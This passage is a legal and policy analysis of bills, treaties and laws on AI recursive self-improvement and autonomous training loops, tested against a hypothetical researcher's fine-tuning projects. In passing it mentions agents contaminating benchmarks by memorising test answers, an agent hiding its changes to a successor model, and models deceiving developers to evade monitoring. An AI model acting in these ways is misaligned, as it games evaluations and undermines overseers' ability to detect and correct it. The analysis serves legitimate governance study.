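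If the ban applied to everyone but the agency dealt only with a few large companies, a university that wanted to study small training loops would need an approval that nobody was set up to give. A power to authorise research directly, like the one in the variola statute, would let the agency approve the study without licensing the university as a frontier developer.

Khanna told CNBC that he based the bill on talks with AI safety nonprofits, not on requests from AI executives. The nonprofits included Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), which measures what AI systems can do, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

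In an interview released on November 11, Casar also said that a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement should be a priority in the next Congress and might attract Republicans. When the interviewer asked how such a ban would work, he pointed to his existing bill, according to Reason. That bill does not define recursive self-improvement, so a shorter bill based on it would still need a definition. Another House bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would have federal officials track self-improvement, according to Whitesides's House office.

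### A wait before each succession

On November 30, 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a required delay of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help develop its successor. The delay would give evaluators time to look for faults before the model could pass them on.

A waiting period slows development more when models replace one another quickly. Suppose a company finishes a new model every 120 days. With a 90-day wait, the newest model can work on its successor for only the last 30 days of each cycle. Until then the company can use the previous model, whose wait has ended, so research continues with slightly older tools. A loop that replaces its own agent every night would slow down far more, from a possible 365 replacements a year to between four and six.

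A statute based on this idea would have to specify when the wait begins. Developers save many versions of a model during training and often update it after release. If every update restarted the wait, a model updated monthly could never help with its successor. If updates didn't restart the wait, a company could present a much stronger model as an update to the old one. Successive modifications cause the same problem for the European one-third rule.

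The definition of "help" matters as much. Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, so if writing code for the successor counted as help, the company's engineers would have to use an older model for that work for two or three months after each new model came out. If only planning and judging the training counted, the newest model could write nearly all of the successor's code during the wait, and a person or an older model would have to make only the decisions.

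The definition of "powerful" would determine whom such a rule binds. If the definition used a compute or revenue threshold from California's law, the rule would be developer-based and cover a few companies that already record when their training runs end. A capability test could extend the rule to anyone who runs a training loop, but a court would have trouble establishing when the wait began, because a person at home can change the date on a file.

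### An international draft

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), from MIRI's technical governance team, goes further than the American bills and includes draft treaty text. The agreement would postpone superintelligence, potentially for decades, until countries have put in place ways to deal with its dangers. The paper discusses the argument of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would lead to human extinction, and how governments should respond if the chance of extinction were only 10%.

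The draft combines limits on the scale of AI training with a prohibition on dangerous AI research. A limit on training compute becomes less effective as researchers find methods that need less compute, and the research ban would slow that progress. With the threefold yearly gain in efficiency assumed earlier, the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold in about 2.1 years. If the ban reduced the yearly factor to 1.5, the same fall would take about 5.7 years. Both factors are illustrative, but they show why a treaty meant to last for decades could not rely on a fixed compute limit.

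Post-training complicates any limit on training compute. Countries that joined a treaty would already have powerful models, which they could keep improving with far less compute than the original training took. A limit on a model's total compute would forbid all further training of the largest existing models, including safety work, while a limit on each new run would allow a long series of small runs. A separate, much lower limit for post-training would reduce the problem, as long as it counted successive runs on the same model together.

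A research ban could apply to people who don't train models. A mathematician who works out a more efficient training method on paper may bring superintelligence closer than a company that fine-tunes a thousand models. A treaty would bind states, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does, and each state would need its own laws to restrain the mathematician. In the United States, such a law would face First Amendment objections because the Constitution protects speech.

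### Whether today's systems already have the traits

Schlangen's main objection to the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is that it would outlaw AI that companies already run. He relies on the sponsors' own press release, in which they assert that AI models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers. He reads both abilities as traits listed in the Act. He also cites METR's early November 2026 estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as models had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. According to Reason, it is debatable whether this counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but the word "automate" has no such qualifier.

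The sponsors could reply that a press release is not a legal test, and that the trait refers to automating "the process" of AI research as a whole. Current evidence partly supports this reading. Anthropic rated none of its research at AL5, the highest level of automation, and reviewers rejected both papers written by the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested. But agents in PostTrainBench planned, ran and judged the training of small models without help. A prosecutor could reasonably call that automation, and some of the open-weight models did it well.

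The words "greatly accelerate" would not settle the matter, because a large amount of automation can produce only a modest acceleration. If AI takes over a share p of the work and does it s times as fast, while people do the rest at their old speed, the whole process speeds up by

1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

With p = 0.26, the share of its research that Anthropic rated at AL4 in September, and s = 10, the process runs about 1.3 times as fast. To double the pace, AI would have to do half of the work, even if it did that half instantly. The formula probably understates the effect, because it assumes that the parts are done one after another and ignores AI's help with work that people still lead. A court would still need to know how much acceleration counts as "greatly", and the reported wording gives no figure.

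The sponsors may want to outlaw today's best systems. They call the situation unacceptable in their press release, and Casar listed AI's capacity to develop new AI "instead of humans" among the capabilities that the bill would immediately halt. But according to Roll Call, he also said that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he looked forward to medical breakthroughs. A model built only to predict the shapes of proteins could remain legal. A general-purpose model that helps a chemist plan experiments can usually write training code too, so it would be harder to exempt. Banning the use of such a model to train a successor, as Khanna's summary suggests, would address most of Schlangen's objection, though a breach would be harder to prove.

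### Innovation and foreign developers

President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that he would not stifle the growth of something bigger than the Industrial Revolution, according to Common Dreams. The economic objection is strongest against the pause, because its length depends on the government. If Congress created the department but underfunded it, or if companies challenged its rules in court, work on advanced systems could stop for years without anyone deciding that it should.

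A pause that covered fine-tuning would also stop some safety work. A developer that finds a model can be tricked into writing malware usually fixes the flaw with further training, which is a modification. The department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which suggests that the sponsors expect such work to continue. An explicit exemption would still be useful, though it would give companies a reason to describe ordinary improvements as repairs.

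The other common objection is that developers abroad would continue during an American pause. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. His bill would direct the government to seek one and to use export controls, and Khanna's calls for much the same, but neither can make China agree. If Chinese companies kept publishing open weights during an American pause, American developers would lose ground. It would also be illegal for Americans to use any of those models that showed a precursor trait.

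Supporters answer that the danger outweighs these drawbacks. Casar said no other industry relies on voluntary commitments based on companies' own tolerance for risk. Some employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, among them Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer who said he was not speaking for his employer. Scholz thought the current path would most likely end in an existential catastrophe, according to the Los Angeles Times. If he is right, preventing that is worth delaying useful products by a few years. But some people who worry about superintelligence still think the bill goes too far. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors but asked for "a more measured approach".

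### Vague criminal laws

American courts can strike down a criminal law as vague if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, or if it lets police and prosecutors decide for themselves whom to charge. In *Kolender v. Lawson* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a California law that required people who loitered to show "credible and reliable" identification. The law gave no standard for judging identification, so the police officer decided whether someone had complied.

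The federal law at issue in *Johnson v. United States* (2015) is closer to the precursor clause. It lengthened the sentences of people with earlier convictions for violent felonies, which included crimes that presented "a serious potential risk" of injury. Judges had to imagine a typical instance of each crime and estimate how dangerous it would be. The Supreme Court found the result too unpredictable. A court deciding whether a trait "could lead to" superintelligence would have a harder task, because superintelligence has never existed.

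The Court added in *Johnson* that it did not doubt the constitutionality of laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to what a defendant actually did. That would help the government if the six traits were a complete list and "could lead to" only explained why they were on it. A court would then be judging an actual system, and experts can test whether that system can automate AI research. They might disagree, as experts do about whether a driver was reckless. If the traits were only examples, a prosecutor could add others, and the objection from *Johnson* would be much stronger.

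Requiring proof of the defendant's state of mind can reduce the problem of vagueness. The Supreme Court recognised this in *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982) and added that vagueness is more tolerable in laws with civil penalties than in those with criminal ones. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), the government charged a man with possessing an unregistered machine gun. He said he had not known that his rifle could fire automatically. The statute did not mention knowledge, but the Court held that the prosecution had to prove he knew, partly because many people innocently own guns and the offence carried up to ten years in prison.

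People who download language models are in a similar position, since two files can look alike while only one contains a model with a forbidden capacity. A knowledge requirement would protect them and still cover companies that run their own capability tests. Congress could instead require only recklessness, but then people who suspected what their model could do and did not check could be convicted.

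The 10²⁵ threshold is clear, but when a publisher does not disclose its compute, a person can break the pause with no practical way of finding out that it applies. The department could publish and update an official list of covered models, which would solve this problem for anyone who checked it before changing a model.

### Code as speech

The First Amendment restricts laws against speech, and American courts have treated computer code as speech for some purposes. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a law professor challenged export rules that restricted posting encryption programs online. A federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, another appeals court agreed that code is speech but upheld an order against publishing a program that unlocked DVDs, because the law behind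 the order targeted what the program did, not what it expressed.

Courts judge a law of that kind by a moderate standard from *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), a case about draft-card burning. The government must show a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing ideas, and the law must not restrict much more speech than that interest requires. A ban on running an autonomous training loop would have a good chance of meeting this standard, because a training run is something a computer does and the government's concern is the resulting system.

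The legal status of bans on possessing or publishing weights is less certain. Weights have a weaker claim to protection than source code, because no person wrote them and nobody can read ideas in billions of numbers. But researchers study weights and build on them, and publishing them is one way to share a result. A court that followed *Corley* would probably still treat a ban as a limit on what the weights do. The government would have to explain why it needed to ban every copy, including those people keep only to study.

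A ban on research like the one in the MIRI draft would face the most serious legal challenge if it covered publication. A law that forbids papers because of the methods they describe restricts speech by its content, and the government must normally show that such a law is narrowly drawn to serve a compelling interest. Preventing human extinction would be a compelling interest, but judges would ask for evidence that a particular paper made extinction more likely. In 1979 a federal judge temporarily stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case after other publications printed similar information. A ban limited to experiments and training runs would avoid much of this problem, but it would leave researchers free to publish.

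The table separates the parts of each draft, since a single bill can contain both kinds of rule.

| Draft and status | What it forbids or delays | Whom it binds | When the limit ends | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, bill: main ban | Developing or deploying superintelligence | Any person or entity | Permanent | Activity-based |
| Same bill: precursor traits | Developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with a listed trait | Any person | No end date in Reason's account | Activity-based, and depends on what a system can do |
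| Same bill: pause | Developing systems trained with over 10²⁵ operations | Developers, and fine-tuners if "development" includes modification | When federal rules and reviews are in place | Activity-based, with a threshold on the model |
| Human Control Over AI Act, planned bill known from a summary: ban | Models that improve themselves or change their own controls | Open until the bill defines who is responsible for a model | When safeguards exist and an agency approves | Mainly activity-based |
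| Same bill: licences and audits | Training or deploying models without a licence | Mainly the leading AI companies | No end date in Stan's account | Mainly developer-based |
| Amodei's wait, proposal | Using a powerful new model to help develop its successor | Depends on how a law defines "powerful" | After 60 to 90 days | Between the two |
| MIRI draft, proposed treaty | Large training runs and dangerous research | States, and people through national laws | When the dangers are under control, potentially after decades | Activity-based, with compute limits |

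## The researcher's position under each rule

The home researcher's model is hypothetical, and its 10 billion active parameters were chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. Real Chinese open-weight models near the legal thresholds are too large for her graphics card, but a university with a shared cluster of processors can run them. Suppose she works at a university in California and a colleague does the same work at a German university.

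### Two base models and a small fine-tune

DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) presents two models, the smaller of which is V4-Flash. DeepSeek-AI and Meituan, the Chinese company that developed *LongCat-2.0*, both publish the number of active parameters (N) and pretraining tokens (D), so C ≈ 6 × N × D gives an estimate of each model's pretraining compute. The last rows of the table are for a researcher who fine-tunes the model on one billion tokens, using H100 processors that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about 40% of their peak.

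| | V4-Flash | LongCat-2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 13 billion | About 48 billion |
| Total parameters | 284 billion | 1.6 trillion |
| Pretraining tokens | 32 trillion | Over 35 trillion |
| Pretraining compute | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 1.01 × 10²⁵ |
| Compute for the fine-tune | 7.8 × 10¹⁹ | 2.9 × 10²⁰ |
| Fine-tune as a share of the base | 0.0031% | 0.0029% |
| Processor time for the fine-tune | 54 hours | 200 hours |

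The EU presumes systemic risk at 10²⁵ training operations, and the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would pause development at the same threshold. Training V4-Flash took a quarter of that number, while training LongCat-2.0 took just over 10²⁵. Both are far below California's threshold of 10²⁶.

The fine-tune's share is almost the same for both models because the active parameters cancel, leaving one billion tokens divided by 32 or 35 trillion. To meet Europe's one-third criterion for becoming a provider, the researcher would need to train on more than 10 trillion tokens. Her actual fine-tune costs about $160 on V4-Flash and $600 on LongCat-2.0, at $3 an hour per processor, which is roughly the rate in PostTrainBench. Memory is a bigger obstacle than cost. At one byte per parameter, storing the model takes four H100s for V4-Flash and 20 for LongCat-2.0, and training requires additional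 memory.

LongCat-2.0's estimated training compute exceeds the 10²⁵ threshold by only 1%, and Meituan rounds both figures behind that estimate. With 47.5 billion active parameters and exactly 35 trillion tokens, the estimate would fall slightly below the threshold. However, the true total is probably above it, because the model was trained on more than 35 trillion tokens and the formula leaves out the compute Meituan used after pretraining.

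Leaving out post-training matters more for DeepSeek's larger model, V4-Pro. It has 49 billion active parameters and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, which gives 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations. Post-training equal to 3.1% of that would bring the total above 10²⁵. *DeepSeek-V4* describes a long post-training process, in which the company trained separate specialist models for fields such as mathematics and coding, applied reinforcement learning to each, and then distilled them into one. Industry observers put the later stages of training at 10% to 20% of the total for reasoning models. V4-Pro is therefore probably above the threshold as well, although a researcher who only multiplied the published numbers would conclude that it was below.

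For some models she could not get even that far. The abstract of *Kimi K3* (2026), which presents Moonshot AI's latest open-weight model, gives 104 billion active parameters but no token count. Its training would pass 10²⁵ FLOP at about 16.0 trillion tokens. The model's predecessor was trained on 15.5 trillion, according to the Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025). Guessing the missing numbers is unreliable. A commenter on the LessWrong essay *On Kimi K3 Its Capabilities and Related Discontents* had estimated about 65 billion active parameters, which would have put the crossing point at 25.6 trillion tokens.

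### Three ways to spend a billion tokens

The researcher can use her billion tokens in three ways.

- Hand tuning: she chooses the data and settings, trains the model once on all one billion tokens, and tests the result.
- Overnight search: an agent tries 40 recipes of 25 million tokens each. It writes the recipes itself and uses each result to plan the next. In the morning she reads the scores and picks the winner.
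- Ten-round loop: an agent running on the base model trains a successor on 100 million tokens, tests it and hands over to it. The successor trains the next one, and so on for ten rounds. She looks at the result only at the end.

The training compute is the same in all three cases. If the agent processes 50 million tokens while running on V4-Flash, its reading and writing add 1.3 × 10¹⁸ operations, less than 2%, so no compute threshold can separate the ten-round loop from hand tuning. The training for the loop takes just under seven hours on eight H100s, so she could run it overnight.

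The risks do differ. Suppose each training run has a 5% chance of introducing a fault that its tests miss, and that faults persist once they appear. Hand tuning then produces a faulty model 5% of the time. The ten-round loop does so with probability

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

The overnight search can be worse than either if the fault raises the score, as memorising the test answers does. If each trial has a 5% chance of such a fault, there is an 87% chance that at least one of the 40 trials has it, and the researcher is likely to pick that trial because it scores best. The contamination in PostTrainBench shows that agents do produce models like this. But the faulty winner of a search is stored until a person decides what to do with it, whereas a faulty successor in the loop plans the next round and judges the resulting model. The 5% is illustrative, and nobody has measured how faults build up over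 ten such rounds.

### Results under four rules

SB 53 and the EU AI Act are law, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is a bill, and the activity-based rule is hypothetical. That last rule would forbid anyone to let an AI system plan, run and judge the training of a successor that takes over the next round, unless a person approves each handover or a public authority has authorised the project.

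| Rule | Researcher | Hand tuning | Overnight search | Ten-round loop | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | California | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Neither base model reaches 10²⁶ operations, and she uses very few herself |
| SB 53 | Germany | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | As above, and she works outside California |
| EU AI Act | California | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | She uses about 0.003% of the original compute, so she isn't a provider |
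| EU AI Act | Germany | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | As above, and the Act excludes research |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act: pause | California | V4-Flash allowed; LongCat-2.0 forbidden if "development" includes fine-tuning | Same | Same | The threshold applies to the model, whoever did the training |
| Same bill: precursor traits | California | Forbidden if the model has a listed trait | Same | Same | Possession is enough |
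| Same bill | Germany | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | American statutes normally apply only in the United States |
| Activity-based rule | California | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden without approvals or authorisation | Only the loop lets successors take over unapproved |
| Activity-based rule | Germany | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden without approvals or authorisation | Same, if Germany or the EU adopted it |

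Neither of the two laws in force makes anyone responsible for the ten-round loop. California's statute doesn't cover the publisher of either model. Meituan would have duties in Europe if it placed LongCat-2.0 on the market there, but they would cover its own model, not what a researcher later did with it. Even those duties may have no practical effect. *On Kimi K3 Its Capabilities and Related Discontents* presumes that Moonshot won't comply with Californian or European rules in practice and that neither government will act for now, though it offers no evidence beyond the author's judgment. If the European Commission did act, it could require a provider to withdraw a model from the market, but the German researcher would still have her copy and would not become its provider.

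If fine-tuning counts as development, the pause would bar the Californian from tuning LongCat-2.0 by hand but allow her to run ten unsupervised rounds on V4-Flash, even though the unsupervised rounds are more dangerous. The threshold makes some sense as a guide to a model's capability, since *DeepSeek-V4* reports that V4-Flash trails V4-Pro on the most complex agent tasks, but it does not account for what she does with the model.

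The clause on precursor traits doesn't separate her three projects either, because it applies to what the model can do. A court would have to decide whether an open-weight model of this class has "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. In DeepSeek's internal tests, V4-Pro at maximum effort performed better as an agent than Claude Sonnet 4.5 and close to Opus 4.5, which had trained small models without help in PostTrainBench. These results are some evidence of the capacity, though companies tend to overrate their own models and V4-Flash is weaker than V4-Pro. The researcher who runs the loop would know what her model can do, because she has watched it train ten successors. Her colleague who tunes the same model by hand may not know, and he would have a better defence because the bill's criminal penalties depend on intent or recklessness.

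Sanders and Casar's ban on superintelligence covers any "person or entity", including universities. A three-year pause would last for most of a student's doctorate.

For most purposes, the bill would not apply to her German colleague. American courts presume that a federal statute applies only within the United States unless Congress clearly indicates otherwise, as the Supreme Court held in *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010). But if the colleague rented processors in Virginia, the training would take place in the United States, and a prosecutor could argue that the bill applied to it.

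The activity-based rule prohibits only the loop because it is worded in terms of succession. If it instead prohibited unapproved training that produces a more capable model, the overnight search would also be illegal whenever the winner was a real improvement. Under the succession wording, the search stays legal even if the researcher uses the winner as the agent the following evening. After ten evenings she has ten successors, as in the loop, but she has looked at each one before it trained the next.

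In Germany, such a rule would have to satisfy Article 5(3) of the Basic Law, which guarantees the freedom of research without listing any exceptions. Legislators can limit that freedom only to protect other constitutional values, such as life and health. In 2010 the Federal Constitutional Court upheld a strict law on genetically modified organisms on that basis, partly because the long-term consequences of releasing them were still unknown. A government defending a rule on training loops could make a similar argument, but it would have to explain why a small loop on a university cluster poses enough risk to justify the restriction.

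### Research exemptions

Two paragraphs of Article 2 exclude research from the EU AI Act. Article 2(6) excludes AI systems and models, and their output, if they are specifically developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on a system or model before it is placed on the market or put into service. This second exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the work must still comply with other EU law, such as data protection law.

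The German researcher is well inside these limits while the fine-tuned model stays in her laboratory. She could leave them in several ways:

- If the university's admissions office uses the model to rank applicants, research is no longer its sole purpose, and the Act treats that use as high-risk.
- If she tries it out on patients at the university hospital, she is testing in real-world conditions, and Article 2(8) no longer applies.
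- If she founds a company that sells it, the company is placing a product on the market.

Publishing the weights alongside a paper is a less clear case. Placing a model on the market requires a commercial activity, and a free academic release may not count as one. But once the model is public, other people will use it for other purposes, and she can no longer show that it serves research alone. The answer hardly matters for her, because her fine-tune is too small to make her a provider.

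Neither paragraph mentions universities or how much of the work a machine does. A company can also rely on Article 2(8) until it places its model on the market. The exclusions cover the ten-round loop as much as hand tuning if its purpose is research or nobody has yet released the result. This makes sense in a law that mainly regulates products. But a legislator who copied these exclusions into a ban on autonomous training would exempt nearly every loop worth worrying about. Training a better model is research and development almost by definition, and the most powerful loops would probably run inside companies on models that no customer has seen.

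New York's original RAISE Act instead excluded accredited colleges and universities from its definition of large developers "to the extent" that they were engaged in academic research. A university that sold access to a model would therefore not be exempt for that part of its work. If it transferred all its rights in a model to a company, the company became the large developer. The exemption would not have helped a student who trained a model for herself, outside any academic project.

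An exemption of this kind will rarely decide a case under the amended act, because the compute threshold would already keep a university out. At the speed assumed for the fine-tune, one H100 would need about 69 million hours to perform 10²⁶ operations. A university with a thousand of them, all working on one model, would need nearly eight years. The revenue test would not exclude a large university, because it counts gross revenue from any source and an institution such as Columbia takes in several billion dollars a year. SB 53 has no separate exemption for universities, but it uses the same compute threshold, so for now they do not need one.

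An activity-based rule has no such threshold to protect universities, so its research exemption would matter a great deal. If it exempted accredited institutions, as New York did, the university researcher could run the ten-round loop and the home researcher could not, even if their successors were identical. Universities have some ways to supervise the work, including ethics committees and administrators who can switch off the cluster. But few ethics committees have experience judging training loops, and the fault rate is the same on campus as at home. Authorising each project, as the variola statute allows, fits the risk better because the authority can examine how the loop works and set conditions.

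### S. 321 and the model's origin

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (S. 321) on January 29, 2025, and the Senate referred it to the Judiciary Committee. This origin-based rule has not become law. Like the Sanders–Casar bill, it will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

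Starting 180 days after enactment, nobody could import AI technology or intellectual property "developed or produced in" China. The definition covers software, chips, patents, trade secrets and anything else that "could be used to contribute to" AI capabilities. "Artificial intelligence" includes any software that uses computation to make or aid decisions, so the ban might cover a Chinese spreadsheet program.

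The bill would also ban American individuals, companies and universities from doing AI research in China (including Hong Kong and Macau) or with a Chinese university, company or government body. They could not transfer information related to AI research directly to or from those institutions. The Californian therefore could not write a paper with a colleague at a Beijing university, even a paper on how to stop training loops from passing on faults.

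The U.S. Senate bill contains no exemption for research. Anyone who wilfully broke the import ban would face criminal penalties under the Export Control Reform Act of up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. For breaches of the research ban, the bill sets fines of up to $1 million for an individual and $100 million for an institution. Either would also lose its federal grants and contracts and be barred from federal financial assistance for five years. For a research university, losing federal money for that long would probably hurt more than the fine. The offence would also count as an aggravated felony under immigration law, so a permanent resident convicted of it could be deported.

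Lawyers could dispute whether downloading weights counts as importation. In *ClearCorrect v. International Trade Commission* (2015), a federal appeals court held that the commission's power over imported "articles" did not extend to digital files sent from abroad. Hawley's text refers to technology and intellectual property rather than "articles". These need not be physical, so a court would more easily find that the text covers a download. If the file came from a server already in the United States, the defence could argue that nothing had crossed the border. The Secretary of Commerce would have to write regulations within 90 days and could use them to try to settle the question.

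If a download does count, the Californian breaks the law as soon as she downloads V4-Flash after the ban begins, whether she then tunes it by hand to grade programming exercises or only reads the weights. Running the ten-round loop on V4-Flash would add nothing to the offence. She would break no law by running the same loop on an American company's model, such as one of Google's Gemma models. Whether she breaks the law therefore depends on the base model, even if the two loops use the same agent software, data and number of rounds, and carry the same 40% chance of a fault.

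The rule would also miss many loops on Chinese models. It forbids importing them but not owning them, so a person who downloaded V4-Flash a day before the ban could run as many rounds as she liked. An American company could build a product on Chinese weights it already had, as Cursor did with Kimi K2.5, and its customers could use the product without importing anything.

Fine-tuning also makes the origin of a model unclear. If the German researcher fine-tunes V4-Flash and sends it to California, more than 99.99% of the training compute came from China, but the last step took place in Germany. If a laboratory in Shanghai fine-tuned Gemma on a billion tokens, the new version might count as "developed" in China. The bill has no equivalent of the European one-third rule, which determines when a modification changes whose model it is.

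Hawley's bill is meant to separate American AI from China's, as its title indicates, not to prevent autonomous training. It might still slow some autonomous training loops, because cutting off Chinese weights could leave American researchers with weaker agents. *Kimi K3* reports that the model outperformed every other open model in its tests. This effect would last only until an American company published weights of similar quality. Researchers in Germany and other countries could keep using the Chinese models.

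### Restricting research and missing the loop

The rules fail in two different ways. SB 53 and the EU AI Act leave the ten-round loop alone, while S. 321 and, on a broad reading, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would stop ordinary fine-tuning. A simple comparison of costs helps to show how much each mistake matters. A restriction is worth having if

Δp × H > n × v

where Δp is how much it reduces the yearly chance of a disaster, H is the cost of that disaster, n is the number of harmless projects it stops each year, and v is the average value of a project.

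Suppose a disaster would cost $1 billion, the property damage threshold for a catastrophic risk in the Obernolte–Trahan draft. A broad rule that stops 2,000 projects a year, each worth $50,000, costs $100 million a year and must reduce the chance of disaster by ten percentage points to break even. A rule against unapproved succession that stops only 20 such projects costs $1 million and needs a reduction of just a tenth of a percentage point. These numbers are invented. If the disaster cost a thousand times more, both rules would be much easier to justify, but the narrow one would still need only a hundredth of the reduction in risk that the broad one needs.

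Estimates of the danger are not much firmer. *On Kimi K3 Its Capabilities and Related Discontents* put the chance that releasing Kimi K3's weights would prove a rather serious mistake at about 2%. That estimate mainly concerned cyberattacks and biological misuse, not training loops. Even if a ban on Chinese models removed that whole 2%, it would justify a cost of $100 million a year only if the disaster cost more than $5 billion. S. 321 would reduce the risk from loops even less, since anyone who wants to run one can switch to an American model.

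The broad rules would also stop some of the research from which governments learn how dangerous the loops are. Two of the four base models in PostTrainBench were Alibaba's, and the experiment that made an open-weight agent better at training models used GLM-5.3, also from China. If S. 321 had been in force, an American team could not have downloaded any of these models for this research, so it would have needed to have copies already.

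Someone who worries about recursive self-improvement would object that the comparison treats two unequal mistakes alike. Congress can repeal a rule that proves too strict, and the researchers can start again, but nobody can recall a dangerous successor once people have copied it. That is a good reason to accept some lost research if the rule prevents the dangerous case. It supports the rule against unapproved succession, but gives little support to S. 321, which leaves a substitute available, or to a compute pause that lets the loop run on any model below 10²⁵ operations.

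The researcher would probably lose little today by not running the loop, because agents have shown weak judgment in open-ended research and smaller agent models have produced poor results. Ten rounds on V4-Flash would most likely yield a somewhat better programming assistant or a slightly damaged one. But agents became much better at training models during 2026, so this estimate may not hold for long.

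Obeying the narrow rule would be a small burden on the researcher. On eight H100s, each round on V4-Flash takes about 41 minutes. If she spends ten minutes after each round reading the scores and the proposed next step, the whole project takes eight and a half hours, so it would fill a long working day instead of running overnight while she sleeps. She might also learn more, because she would see in which round the improvement stopped.

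Those checks would ruin an experiment like PostTrainBench, which measures what agents do without help. If its designers extended it to succession, with each model training the next, they could not comply by approving each handover, because the results would then partly reflect human judgment. They would need authorisation before they began, and if the authority took six months to grant it, the models they had planned to test might already be out of date.

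## How a violation would be noticed

A developer-based rule produces much of its own evidence, because covered companies have to send reports to the government. If a company files nothing, officials can see that the report is missing without inspecting the company. Under a rule against unapproved succession, nobody expects a report from the university researcher, so if she lets ten successors take over from one another overnight, someone has to find other evidence of it.

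### What covered developers must report

SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), contains four main reporting duties:

- Every frontier developer publishes a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Large developers add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and explain how far outside evaluators took part.
- Large developers publish their framework, review it at least once a year, and publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification.
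- Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. They do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule of their own.
- Every frontier developer reports a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police.

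The summaries of internal use are the most likely to mention a training loop, but they cover the company's risk assessments and need not list the loops it runs. A loop that replaced its agent every night would also go through about 90 successors between summaries. State law exempts the summaries from public records requests, so outsiders cannot compare them with what they know from other sources.

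Most kinds of critical safety incident involve actual harm, such as a death after a developer loses control of a model. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke the deception. An agent that hid its changes to a successor could qualify. But the 15-day period doesn't begin unless someone notices the deception.

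The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, but only from large developers. These developers may redact trade secrets from what they publish but must keep the full version for five years, so an investigator could request it later. The statute does not require a company to announce that it has crossed the compute threshold. In late January 2026, LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* counted two publicly known frontier developers, xAI and OpenAI, and only OpenAI was publicly known to be a large one.

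The EU requires a provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the test for high-impact capabilities, according to the Commission's *Article 52*, a consolidated text of the AI Act's notification procedure. The Act presumes that a model meets the test if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The two weeks start earlier if the provider learns beforehand that the model will meet the test. If the Commission discovers an unreported model, it can designate the model as posing systemic risk, and it must publish a list of such models. A company planning a large run therefore leaves a record before the run ends, but the researcher's fine-tune of a finished model would not require notification.

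*Article 55* of the Act also requires providers of these models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets specific deadlines for its signatories. BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The two days start when the company becomes aware of the disruption, and the company need only reasonably suspect that its model was the cause, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). Signatories also give the AI Office a report on each model's risks before placing the model on the market.

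The European Commission's *Complaints channel downstream providers using general purpose AI models* explains that businesses that build on a model can complain to the Commission about its provider. These businesses are well placed to notice missing documentation but would rarely know how the provider trained the model.

Incident reports depend on records that may not last. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, describes the Commission's concern that by the time a provider learns of an incident, its early signs are often scattered and easily overwritten. Providers should therefore document relevant information continuously. This is especially useful for training loops, since a fault may enter in round two and cause visible harm months after round ten.

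Companies write all these reports about themselves. An auditor could check them, as the Obernolte–Trahan draft would require for large developers, but if the framework did not mention training loops, the auditor might have little reason to look for one. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the draft also includes whistleblower protections from earlier bipartisan bills.

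### What insiders can reveal

An employee may know something that no report contains, such as whether the person who approves each training run reads the results. SB 53 forbids frontier developers to retaliate against a "covered employee" who reports a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the statute's reporting rules. The employee can go to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with power to investigate. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel, update the employee monthly, and normally share employees' reports with officers and directors every quarter.

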